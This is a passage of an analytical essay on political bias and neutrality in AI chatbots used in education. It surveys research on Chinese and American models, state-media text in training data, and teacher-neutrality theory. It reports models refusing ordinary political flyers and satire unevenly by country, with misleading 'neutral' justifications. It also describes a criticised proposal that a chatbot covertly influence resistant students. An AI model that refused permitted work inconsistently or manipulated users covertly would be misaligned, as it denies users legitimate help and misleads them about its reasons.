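Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons, since companies keep their training data secret. They suggest that the amount of English on the web may play a part, and that Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. They also suspect that the common practice of training models to be harmless contributes, since harmlessness closely resembles the care that Americans rated so highly. A Chinese company that used a standard training method could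 give its model that value without ever deciding to.

The label "American" only loosely describes what the moral questionnaire measured. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. The researchers found that the models' tilt towards Americans was far larger, but Chinese opinion on these items varies so much that no model could match it closely. Five models refused to answer some of the World Values Survey questions, including the one on abortion, and were left out of the main analysis of that survey.

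Chinese models therefore appear to reflect Chinese views when they describe political figures and American views when they answer moral surveys. Both results can be true because the studies covered different topics. The World Values Survey has questions about political regimes but lacks Chinese answers to some of them, so Haslett and colleagues used items on personal and social ethics. Their results don't show what a Chinese model would write about the Communist Party. A developer in Beijing has much more reason to check how its model describes Xi Jinping than how it answers questions about divorce.

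Buyl and colleagues also compared models with other models, while Haslett and colleagues compared models with people. On a scale where the typical American answer is 0 and the typical Chinese answer is 10, American models might score 1 and Chinese models 3. The Chinese models' answers would then be more typically Chinese than the American models' answers, but still much closer to those of Americans than to those of the Chinese public.

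This limits what Liu and Zhao's remedy can achieve. A university that replaces ChatGPT with a domestic model will probably get different descriptions of dissidents and statesmen, but it may get almost the same assumptions about family, sex and punishment. These topics are also part of ideological and political education, which includes a compulsory course on morality and law.

### Chinese state media in American models

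Values can also pass from China into American models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) shows that text from the Chinese state has entered the training data of American models and probably affects their answers.

They began with two collections of state-coordinated news: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long stretches of the same wording. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so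 a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matching documents.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the developers' models had seen state-coordinated media by giving them the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

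To test cause and effect, the researchers next took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on different kinds of Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, but the answer from the version trained on the most scripted news was that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

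Commercial models showed the pattern expected from this experiment. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine assistants pick the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75% of the time, compared with about half the time, as expected by chance, on questions unrelated to China. When another model judged answers to the political questions, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The difference also appeared with real users' questions about Xi or the Party.

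The team then looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in its own language compared with English. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, and that they cannot know how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. They base their argument on the consistency of all the results. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that a similar audit found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models the team first tested.

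These findings weaken Shang and Liu's version of the charge against ChatGPT. An American model that consistently defended the West would not give answers more favorable to Beijing when the user switched to Chinese. Yan Ruifeng's explanation, which blames the training text, fits the findings better, but the text behind a Chinese answer is less Western than Yan assumes. When a Chinese student writes to an American chatbot in Chinese, some of the wording in the answer comes from the Party's own Publicity Department.

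The evidence also shows why "the values of those who make them" is too narrow a description. OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to repeat Chinese state media, and the officials who wrote the scripts had no part in building the model. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has been unintentional so far, but they worry that governments will now try to exert it on purpose.

### What models refuse to write

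A model can also favour one side by refusing certain tasks. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, in March 2026. The models received seven kinds of request about political authorities in five places that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The test covered four leaders or institutions per place, made each request five times and produced 13,524 usable responses.

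The models refused 14% of the requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. Every request was in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the user was not subject to any of the restrictive laws. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts and refused all five times to write one against Xi Jinping. One of its refusals to write a flyer against the Turkish president included the claim that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country".

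The Board could not determine the cause. Models may have absorbed local taboos from their training text, or their developers may have made them cautious about protests in places where protesters go to prison. Many refusals mentioned danger to individuals, but a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. The legal explanation does not fit Taiwan well, because Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the critical requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. General caution about anything related to China would explain this better than local law would.

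The results also varied greatly between models. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none about permissive places and 30% about restrictive ones. For several Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, the report's text and tables give conflicting figures, so its rankings of individual models may be unreliable. The Board tested the underlying models, not the chatbot apps, which may behave differently.

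Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether the user should support a government. Here the Board counted a reply that gave both sides and no verdict as a refusal. Models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, often citing the risks to protesters.

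The verdict on a model's values depends heavily on the task. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, which a Chinese dissident could cite as proof of deference to Beijing. But whenever it gave a definite answer on supporting a leader or institution in the restrictive countries, it said no, nearly always citing human rights. Shang and Liu could cite those answers as proof of Western bias.

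### No stance and the wrong stance

Critics in the Chinese literature accuse chatbots both of having no stance and of having the wrong one. The first accusation is usually that a chatbot gives no verdict, and the second is usually about its framing. Both can be true, because a model can withhold a verdict while its framing favours one side. Yang's two uses of "value neutrality" are compatible in the same way.

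The study of political figures is good evidence that models carry their makers' values. In its first step, Buyl and colleagues asked the models only to describe the figures, not to give an opinion of them, and the descriptions still differed in warmth according to the model's origin and language. A teacher who read one description might find nothing to object to, because the slant became visible only when the researchers compared thousands of them.

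A single model can draw both complaints on the same question. In an example from Waight and colleagues, retold in the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'". A lecturer in a school of Marxism would object that the English answer takes the wrong stance and the Chinese answer takes none.

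The Chinese answer gives no verdict, but it is not neutral in every sense. It makes everything depend on the definition of democracy, which leaves room for the official concept of whole-process people's democracy, as the English answer does not. Both answers could be criticised for their framing. Someone who defines democracy by competitive elections would say that the Chinese answer favours the Chinese government, while someone who accepts the official concept would say that the English answer applies a Western definition without mentioning it.

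Li, Huang and Gu (2024), in *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, go further and argue that modesty helps to hide the values. They list a display of weakness (*zizhu shiruo*) among the ways ChatGPT can pass on values unnoticed. On this reading, a chatbot that admits its limits would make users less guarded, which explains how a scholar can regard a disclaimer as part of the problem. The study is descriptive, however, and it would take an experiment with readers to show that modest answers persuade more.

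The word "neutral" can serve the same purpose in a refusal. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against Xi, it called itself a "helpful and neutral AI assistant" that does not attack world leaders, yet it wrote the flyer against Trump in all five attempts. Each refusal looks like taking no position when read alone, but comparison with the Trump flyers shows a failure of even-handedness that in this case protects the Chinese leader.

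One version of the first complaint is harder to reconcile with this view. Yue and Chen say that a model without a stance follows the user's own line of thought. If that were the full explanation, the slant would come from the student rather than from the maker or the training text. Haslett and colleagues' results count against this, because telling a model that it was Chinese hardly changed its moral answers. But a stated nationality is a weak hint, and a leading question about collective effort may have more effect. A model may well have a default framing for open questions but adopt the user's framing when the user insists. Chinese students could then get somebody else's assumptions when they ask neutral questions and their own when they ask leading ones.

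The two complaints also need different fixes. A school can easily supply a missing verdict by putting one in the system prompt. With that change, the reply to the student who asks for a comparison of Chinese and Western democracy would end with the verdict that the Chinese system is superior. But it might still compare how often governments lose elections and how freely newspapers criticise them. To change that, the school would also have to choose the facts and definitions.

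## The debate over teacher neutrality, and what it asks of a chatbot

Teachers, like chatbots, have to choose which facts and definitions to use in political lessons. For more than fifty years, educators and philosophers have argued about whether teachers should keep their own views out of the classroom. The best-known positions come from Britain, West Germany, the United States and Brazil. All of them assume a person in front of a class, so each needs some adjustment when a pupil asks a chatbot instead.

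### The neutral chairman

The Humanities Curriculum Project, which the English educationist Lawrence Stenhouse led from 1967, tried to make neutrality a working method. Barry MacDonald, who had run the project's evaluation, reports in *Safari Profiles* (1975) that the project cost about £250,000 and was tried in 36 schools in England and Wales.

Stenhouse's team wanted to know how a teacher in a democracy should handle controversial questions of value. They started from five premises. Teachers should take up such questions with adolescents, mainly through discussion. The discussion should protect differences of opinion rather than work towards consensus. Teachers should accept a "criterion of neutrality", meaning that their job included not promoting their own views. They remained responsible for the quality of the learning. A teacher chairing a discussion could therefore take no position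 on whether a war was just and still insist that pupils read the evidence properly.

Pupils sat in a circle, ideally no more than fifteen, with a pack of materials on a theme such as war, poverty or the family. The teacher listened, summarised, introduced new evidence, put up with silences and stopped the group from agreeing too early. Teachers ordinarily check that everyone understands a text before discussing it, but Stenhouse's team put discussion first because they believed that it could help pupils understand a hard text.

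MacDonald reports results ranging from dismal failure to spectacular success, and says schools proved much more authoritarian than they had realised. Tests suggested that pupils of trained teachers improved in language skills and self-esteem, but he calls the testing seriously flawed. Critics on the left called the project "bourgeois indoctrination", critics on the right saw it as a dangerous revolution, and academics complained of ethical relativism. The Schools Council, which had helped to pay for the project, suppressed its materials on race.

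A chatbot can do much of what the chairman did, including summarising, supplying evidence and, with a suitable system prompt, keeping to the rule against giving opinions. But the chairman's neutrality depended on the pupils to supply opposing views. A chatbot usually answers one pupil alone, so the pupil meets no disagreement unless the chatbot writes it. What it writes also determines which views the pupil hears about and how convincing each one sounds. Stenhouse had his team compile the packs and the teacher chair the discussion, which kept the two jobs separate. The packs were also slanted, and MacDonald calls them "culture-bound", but everyone in the group had the same pages and could argue about them.

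A teacher can bring back disagreement among pupils when a class uses a chatbot. In an Austrian lesson plan by Marchhart and Schmutzer, *„Lass mal ChatGPT fragen“*, pupils take different political positions on a topic and write prompts that push a chatbot's answer toward their position. They find out how much the wording of a question affects the reply. Yue and Chen see a chatbot's tendency to follow its user as a danger, but this lesson has pupils study it.

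### Teachers who say what they think

The British philosopher Mary Warnock objected to the neutral ideal in *The Neutral Teacher* (1975). She argued that pupils have to learn how a person gets from evidence to a conclusion, and that a teacher who always stops short of the conclusion cannot show them. She thought pupils need to see someone hold a view and defend it, especially on moral questions.

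Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy later collected some of the missing evidence in American high schools, which they report in *The Political Classroom* (2015). Teachers split evenly on whether it was appropriate to share their views. Among students, 79% thought it was fine, and about 77% did not expect to adopt the teacher's opinion. The 23% who did expect to move towards it were more likely to come from families of low socio-economic status and to know little about politics. Hess and McAvoy found no evidence that whole classes shifted towards their teacher's ideology. However, students whose teachers kept their views private liked having to work issues out for themselves, and they were more likely to feel responsible for taking part.

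Most of these figures come from students' reports about themselves, and people can be wrong about what influences them. The figures are still evidence against the fear that students will simply adopt their teacher's views.

McAvoy (2017), in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, concludes that teachers should decide case by case, considering their class, their aims and the research, rather than follow a single rule. They may share a view as one among many, which differs from trying to persuade students of it. In one of her cases, a teacher named Mr. Ford has spent two weeks teaching gun rights when his class divides evenly over a ban on assault rifles. When a student asks what he thinks, he declines to say and asks someone from each side to give the best argument for the view they reject. McAvoy thinks he could also have answered honestly, since students who had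 studied the question for two weeks would be unlikely to simply adopt his opinion.

A chatbot could use Mr. Ford's reply with a single pupil by asking the pupil for the best case against their own view. His judgement is harder to reproduce, because he knew what his students had read and how the discussion was going, while a chatbot often has only the question. A pupil who knows little about politics can type the same question as a well-informed one, but may be especially ready to follow a stated opinion.

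Pupils also have less to examine when a chatbot discloses its view than when a teacher does. They partly know a teacher's life and commitments and can ask about them, and Yan and Qin's argument from the teacher's example relies on this too. A chatbot that recommends a ban can only give reasons for it. Pupils can test those reasons, and the chatbot can do part of what Warnock wanted by arguing from evidence to a conclusion in front of them.

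In another of McAvoy's cases, a teacher arrives at school during the 2016 election wearing a Hillary Clinton button. If her colleagues wear a variety of buttons, hers is one message among several, but if they all wear the same one, the school seems to have taken a side. A chatbot that gives its opinion to every pupil in a school system is closer to the second situation. Individual teachers may disagree with it, but that helps only the pupils who also ask them.

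Keeping quiet does not solve everything either, because teachers can share their views without noticing. McAvoy describes an economics teacher who remarks in passing that all the indicators show an improvement under President Obama, and that anyone who says otherwise is ignorant. She points out that the claim depends on the indicators and the period. She and Hess use the term "political seepage" for moments like this, when a disputable view slips out as if it were a plain fact. Teachers who do this typically don't remember it and believe they never share their politics. The slanted descriptions that Buyl and colleagues measured resemble seepage more than disclosure, so a rule against stating opinions would leave most of that slant in place.

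### Balance as a rule in Germany and England

In West Germany in the 1970s, disputes over civics syllabuses had become an extension of party politics. In 1976 the state agency for civic education in Baden-Württemberg invited experts from the rival camps to the village of Beutelsbach. Wehling (1977), in *Konsens à la Beutelsbach?*, set down three principles that he believed none of them had contested. He put a question mark in his title and called the result his subjective impression. According to Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, German civics teachers have since come to accept the principles generally:

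- Teachers may not overwhelm pupils. They must not use any means to catch pupils off guard with desirable opinions and so keep them from forming an independent judgement.
- Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in the classroom.
- Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways of influencing the situation accordingly. A later version adds shared responsibility for society as a whole.

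For Wehling, the ban on overwhelming pupils separates political education from indoctrination. Yan and Qin's proposal that a chatbot should work implicitly on resistant students would break this ban, because it depends on the students not noticing. A chatbot could also break it without covert influence, by giving a one-sided account in a completely confident tone.

The duty to present controversy does not oblige teachers to hide their opinions. Wehling thought that a teacher's own view becomes "relatively uninteresting" once the opposing views get a proper hearing. He also asked whether teachers should act as a corrective by giving special attention to positions foreign to their pupils' political and social backgrounds. Reinhardt turns this into advice for different classes. If the pupils already disagree, the teacher only has to moderate, though she must enforce some minimal rules if they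 become aggressive. If they all agree, she should bring in other points of view. If they are bored, she may provoke them with an opinion, whether or not she holds it, but she must explain the tactic afterwards.

A pupil alone with a chatbot most resembles a class in which everyone agrees. On Reinhardt's advice, the chatbot should usually introduce views the pupil has not considered, which may mean giving them more than half the space. The Beutelsbach approach therefore differs from a policy of giving each view equal space. It requires information about what the pupil already thinks, and asking would be better than guessing from the pupil's language or nationality, which would invite stereotypes. Pupils may not enjoy having their views challenged, and developers often train chatbots on ratings that reward agreeable answers.

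The third principle suggests a more modest use. Before the municipal elections in North Rhine-Westphalia, Fischer, Abdelrahim and Poitz (2025) explored whether generative AI could make party programmes more accessible, in *Benefits and Limitations of Using GenAI for Political Education and Municipal Elections*. Pupils who understand the programmes can better judge which party would serve their interests. The chatbot doesn't need a position of its own for this, but it must be even-handed, because a summary can make one party sound more sensible than another.

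In England, section 407 of the *Education Act 1996* places the duty of balance on the local authority, the governing body and the head teacher. They must take reasonably practicable steps to secure "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come to pupils' attention at school or in activities the school organises. Similar duties apply to academies and independent schools.

In 2007, a parent challenged the government's distribution of Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools. According to the New Law Journal's report of the case, the government accepted that the film presented political views, but the two sides disagreed about the meaning of "partisan" and the extent of the duty of balance. Mr Justice Burton took "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate, which does not require equal time for each side. He allowed schools to show the film with guidance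 notes for teachers.

The ruling suggests that an English school could treat the answers of a chatbot that leans to one side as it would treat the film, as material that a teacher puts in context. The duty would stay with the school, whatever the developer said about the model's neutrality. But a teacher can watch a film in advance and show every pupil the same one, whereas a chatbot may give each pupil a different answer, and the teacher may read none of them. Pupils would have to save their conversations or bring them to class before anyone could correct any imbalance. The duty also covers only school and its activities, so it would not seem to apply to a pupil who consults a chatbot at home out of curiosity.

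### Which questions to teach as open

Anyone applying a rule of balance must decide which questions it covers. The British philosopher Michael Hand proposed a test in 2008 that he calls the epistemic criterion. As *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) summarizes it, teachers should teach a claim as true if it is known to be true. If it is not known but has enough support to be a live possibility, they should explain it without trying to persuade pupils either way.

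In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand (2020) applies the test to moral standards. When there are decisive reasons for a standard, such as the rule that people should keep promises, teachers should try to bring pupils to understand and accept those reasons. When the arguments are inconclusive, as in Hand's examples of the duty to vote and the duty not to eat meat, teachers should explain both sides and leave pupils to form a considered view. When there are decisive reasons against a standard, such as a prohibition on homosexual acts, teachers should help pupils see what is wrong with the arguments for that standard.

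Hand argues that teachers should not avoid this sorting by treating every standard as controversial, because presenting a well-justified standard as a matter of reasonable disagreement is "tantamount to deception". His objection also applies to a chatbot that always gives both sides. If it gave equal space to each side when a pupil asked whether cheating is wrong, it would misstate how strong the arguments are. This policy appeals to developers because it saves them from deciding which questions are settled. Hand's test would require them to decide this for a great many questions, and a mistake would reach every pupil who used the model.

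Hess and McAvoy prefer a test that requires less judgement about arguments. They treat a political issue as open if it has traction in public life, for example on ballots, in courts, in party platforms or in political movements. A developer could check this by following the news, but the result depends on the country. The question of whether one party should govern permanently does not appear on any Chinese ballot, so someone who applied the test mechanically there might call it closed. Hess and McAvoy designed their test for democracies. McAvoy, like the political theorist Amy Gutmann, argues that schools in a democracy may teach democratic values and need not be neutral towards undemocratic views. A general-purpose model has users in both democratic and undemocratic countries, so its developer has no single public sphere to consult.

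Hand's test does not vary with the country in this way, but people who use it can disagree about what counts as decisive. A theorist in a school of Marxism might hold that the study of history has established the Party's leading role, and so teach it as settled. Hand defines indoctrination as bringing people to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument. He would probably reply that if the evidence for a belief is inconclusive, reason alone will not reliably produce agreement, so the teacher will need manipulation or emotional pressure. The theorist would deny that the evidence is inconclusive, and the test cannot settle that dispute.

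Hand and Xi might partly agree about method. Hand accepts what he calls steering, in which a teacher uses questions and prompts to guide a discussion to a conclusion fixed in advance. Xi calls for much the same technique when he demands questions that lead students to the conclusion, but Hand would allow it only for conclusions that the evidence supports.

Tillson objects that Hand's distinction between persuading and merely explaining depends on the teacher's intention, so two teachers could behave identically and only one of them would be at fault. This weakness matters more for chatbots than for teachers, because nobody knows quite what it would mean for a chatbot to intend to persuade. Tillson looks instead for observable signs, such as whether a teacher asserts a claim or marks pupils down for denying it. A school can look for similar signs in a chatbot by checking whether it gives lower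 marks to equally good essays that reach an unwelcome conclusion.

Tillson also limits the test to claims on which a false belief would have serious consequences, so developers would have fewer claims to decide on. Hand has not narrowed it this far. In *Revisited* (2025), he surveys the objections made since 2008 and defends the criterion again.

### Freire's rejection of neutrality

The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire thought that neutral teaching was a pretence. The popular saying that there is no neutral education comes from Richard Shaull's introduction to *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, as Civic Educator points out, but Freire makes the same claim in *Pedagogy of Freedom*: "Education never was, is not, and never can be neutral". He means that schools both reproduce the dominant ideology and expose it, and that teachers cannot avoid taking part. His example is land reform, which he thought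 the ranchers' lobby would never want schools to discuss. On his view, a teacher who leaves it out helps the ranchers, even without meaning to. Freire is mainly denying neutrality of effect.

Freire adds that teachers cannot hide where they stand, because students watch and evaluate them, but he does not conclude that teachers may impose their politics. He thinks teaching means creating the conditions in which students can produce knowledge, and he condemns the "banking system", in which a teacher deposits finished content in passive students. He also wants students to see their teachers disagree with one another respectfully. He would therefore side with Yan and Qin against a teacher who takes no position, but he would object to a course whose conclusions nobody may question.

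A follower of Freire would have two concerns about a chatbot. It may claim to have no opinions while its framing supports the established order, and it makes "banking" education very easy, since a pupil can request a finished answer and copy it down. A developer can reduce the second problem by having the chatbot question the pupil before it explains anything. To address the first, the people who built or adapted the chatbot have to say openly what it stands for, because only they can.

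### Two good answers about democracy

A good answer to the first-year student's question about Chinese and Western democracy would be different under the Beutelsbach principles than under Hand's test.

Under the Beutelsbach approach, the chatbot would start with the dispute over what "democracy" means. Wehling used this word as an example. His experts did not have to agree on whether democracy is a form of state or a way of life, as long as pupils heard the competing views. The chatbot would explain democracy both as competition between parties and as whole-process people's democracy, and would judge both systems by each standard. As a corrective, it would give more room to the case for competitive elections and to Chinese and foreign critics of one-party rule, because this student has heard the official account since primary school. A pupil in Hamburg who asked the same question would read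 more about consultation, long-term planning and why many Chinese citizens support their system. Both would have to reach their own verdict. Following the third principle, the chatbot might ask each of them how a resident could get a polluting factory closed under either system.

Under Hand's test, the two students could get the same answer. The chatbot would state as facts, not as one side's opinion, that British voters can remove their national government at an election, that Chinese voters cannot, and that Chinese incomes have risen very fast since the late 1970s. Whether economic success can justify the absence of competitive elections is a question of value, and the developer has to decide how strong the arguments are. If they are inconclusive, the chatbot should set them out without taking a side. If the developer finds the case for a right to choose one's government decisive, the chatbot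 should argue for that right and answer the objections. The Beutelsbach principles would still require it to present the matter as controversial, since governments and scholars dispute it.

Each answer has a weakness. The Beutelsbach rule covers political controversy as well as scholarly controversy, so a government could turn an established fact into a "view" just by denying it persistently. Wehling noticed that his experts never discussed a related question, whether teachers must accept a prejudice as one more controversial opinion. The answer based on Hand's test is better protected against official denial, but it depends on who sorts the questions. Developers in California and Beijing could both apply the test sincerely and produce chatbots that tell the student opposite things with equal confidence.

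## The view that political neutrality is impossible

Some researchers think no rule of balance could make a chatbot neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Some of their arguments come from political philosophy, and others are based on how developers build models. They still want developers to get as close to neutrality as possible.

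The philosophers cited for this view were writing about states. Some of their arguments are weaker when applied to chatbots, because a chatbot can set out several views in the same answer, while a state has to choose one law for everybody.

### The values behind neutrality

Anyone who recommends neutrality already believes that tolerance and civility are good. Fisher and colleagues take this point from Rawls and treat it as a paradox, since a policy of favouring no values starts by favouring some. The American legal scholar Michael Perry similarly argued in 1989 that neutral politics competes with theocratic and Stalinist politics, and that no argument for choosing neutral politics can be neutral among the three. Iwasa quotes Perry and agrees with him in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010).

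An instruction to give both sides of every political dispute has the same problem, because it assumes that people ought to hear both sides and make up their own minds. A lecturer who believes that students should reach a particular conclusion rejects that assumption, and could fairly say that the instruction alone puts the chatbot at odds with the course.

This argument rules out neutrality among all values, as well as the strictest form of procedural neutrality, which appeals to no moral values. But it leaves even-handedness possible, because a rule can rest on values without favouring any of the parties it covers. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, calls neutrality of this kind a "downstream" value. In his example, the United States stays neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. Its motive is not neutral, but it still favours neither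 country. Similarly, a British school that values democracy might have its chatbot give pupils equal help writing speeches for Labour, the Conservatives or any other party.

Fisher and colleagues concede that a state may be able to avoid justifying its principles by claiming that one view of the good life is superior, provided that people accept that this restraint itself depends on values such as tolerance.

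Not everyone accepts those values. Rudisill's *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill* compares two liberal foundations for neutrality. John Stuart Mill wanted the state to be neutral among ways of life because he thought happiness consisted in living by one's own choices. Rawls relied on political values that he hoped people with very different beliefs could share. Rudisill then considers a Calvinist, as Mill described him, who believes that everything good in human life comes from obeying God. If the Calvinist also believes that everyone else must obey, he will reject both foundations. Patten would reply that the state owes no neutrality to outlooks hostile to other people's freedom to live by their own, which may justify excluding the Calvinist but does not make the exclusion neutral.

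Choosing to be neutral on an issue can also mean taking a side. Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, discusses Stephen Douglas, the American senator who argued in 1858 that the federal government should take no view on slavery and let each territory decide. That policy is reasonable only if slavery is not the grave wrong its opponents said it was. Matthews (2018) explains in *Rawls and the Chimera of Neutrality* that Sandel applies the same reasoning to abortion. Some supporters of abortion rights say the state should not decide whether a foetus is a person, but if a foetus is a person, the law they defend is gravely unjust.

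A chatbot that listed arguments for and against slavery as if the matter were open would make the same mistake as Douglas. Its developer must therefore judge which moral questions are settled, whether by Hand's test or another.

### The middle of the spectrum

Fisher and colleagues argue that moderate views are political positions too, so a developer can't avoid bias by training a chatbot to give moderate answers.

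They cite Iwasa's numerical version of the argument. Suppose people want different amounts of some good and dislike getting either too much or too little. A wants −4 and B wants 6, so the state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is 5 away from both. Then C joins them, wanting exactly 1. Supplying 1 now gives C exactly what C wants, and no amount is equally far from what all three want.

No point on a line is equally far from three different points on that line. If people disagree about two separate matters, such as taxes and immigration, three positions that do not lie on one line do have a point equally far from all of them, the centre of the circle that passes through them. With a fourth person's position added, there is usually no such point.

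Equal distance is a poor goal in any case. Iwasa notes that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. That amount would be 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what A, B and C want, and these distances are nearly equal in proportion. By this standard, a chatbot could come close to neutrality by giving irrelevant answers to every political question.

The state in Iwasa's example has to choose one number. If some people want a voting age of 16 and others want 18, a chatbot can present the case for each, and for 17 if that has supporters, without recommending any of them. The argument does show that a moderate verdict is still a position, but not that a chatbot must give a verdict. However, an answer has limited space, so somebody must still decide which views to include.

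### Silence and the stronger side

Fisher and colleagues also argue that doing nothing favours the stronger side, for example when a country stays out of a war between unequal opponents. Iwasa discusses an example that the philosopher Joseph Raz took from Alan Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children both ask their father for support. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both children equally.

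If a chatbot refuses to compare Chinese and Western democracy, a student in China is left with the textbook and the lecture, which favour the official account. A student in Germany has different textbooks, so the same refusal helps a different side.

Raz used the quarrel to show that neutrality and fairness are different. If the father stays out, he may be neutral, but he is unfair to the younger child. To show that he has no neutral option, one would have to argue that both helping and not helping can be partial.

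Iwasa finds such an argument in another example from Raz. In it, Uruguay had no trade or other relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but it could have supplied something useful to both countries that only one of them was short of. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay hindered that country by doing nothing. But if it had started supplying militarily useful goods to one side after the fighting began, most people would have said that it was no longer neutral. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare its conduct. Wojciech Sadurski, another legal philosopher, replied that the baseline should be what the warring countries could rationally expect from others. Iwasa answers that rational expectations can differ even in the same circumstances.

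A chatbot's effects also depend on what they are compared with. A refusal changes little compared with having no chatbot, but compared with a full answer, it deprives the student of arguments that the textbook may leave out. Silence is therefore not reliably neutral in effect, and nobody can judge neutrality of effect without choosing a baseline. This does not make neutrality impossible once someone has chosen a baseline. A chatbot can also avoid much of the problem by giving a full answer without a verdict.

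### Intentions and consequences

Fisher and colleagues also argue that it is infeasible to determine whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions. They cite Merrill and Weinstock's collection *Political Neutrality* (2014) for the point about intentions.

This shows a limit on what we can know, not that neutrality is impossible. A chatbot could be neutral in aim or effect without anyone being able to prove it, just as a coin can be perfectly fair even though no number of tosses can prove that it is.

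Partial checks are also possible. Instructions to raters, system prompts and internal messages are evidence of what a developer intended, and experiments can estimate effects. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 students into two equal groups, let one group discuss a referendum with a chatbot, and then ask everyone how they would vote. If opinion is close to evenly split, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. With 20,000 students, it is about 1.4 points. The researchers could not prove that the chatbot had no effect, but they could show that any effect was probably too small to matter. They would still miss effects that took years to appear.

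Rawls was more pessimistic about whole societies. He called it futile to try to counteract the effects of their basic institutions, or even to establish for political purposes how deep those effects go. Some of these effects cannot be removed without abandoning the institutions. For example, a religion that survives only by controlling the state and persecuting its rivals will disappear where the law protects freedom of conscience. Neutrality of effect is then impossible, however well the effects are measured. A single chatbot has much less influence than a constitution, but a similar conflict could arise. If it teaches pupils to ask for evidence, beliefs that depend on going unquestioned will probably lose support.

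Most political philosophers also reject neutrality of effect, although Clarke (2014), in *Consequential Neutrality Revivified*, defends a version of it.

Neutrality of aim has another weakness, even when we know what the aims are. Patten imagines legislators who make one religion official only because they expect this to increase the state's authority among the majority. They make no judgement about whether the religion is true or valuable, but the policy clearly favours it. Similarly, a company might train its chatbot to praise the governing party only to keep its operating licence. The chatbot's answers would be slanted even if the company had no wish to persuade anyone.

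### Training data, raters and chance

The first technical argument is that training texts and human raters have political leanings. Fisher and colleagues write that these leanings can bias a model, often unintentionally but sometimes by design. The experiment in which scripted Chinese news changed Llama 2's answers is good evidence that training text can have this effect.

But a model can lean less than the material used to train it. Developers can correct a slant they have measured by adding texts, recruiting different raters or training the model further. A model that still leans can be useful to people who know how far and in which direction, because they can allow for it. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that recent methods have reduced bias along specific dimensions, and they call removing it completely "an unsolved research challenge", which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

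But a developer has to decide what counts as balance, whereas the owner of the scale knows what a kilo is. A balanced panel of raters might have equal numbers from each major party, or numbers in proportion to each party's share of the vote. Or it might represent the whole population, including people who never vote. For a chatbot with users around the world, the developer must also decide which countries to include.

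Chance creates a separate problem. A model gives each possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Imagine a model whose answers to one question lean left half the time and right half the time. If a left-leaning answer scores −1, a balanced answer 0 and a right-leaning answer +1, the average score is:

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

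The model is neutral only on average. If thirty pupils ask the question once each, every pupil gets a slanted answer, and the chance that exactly fifteen answers lean each way is only about 14%.

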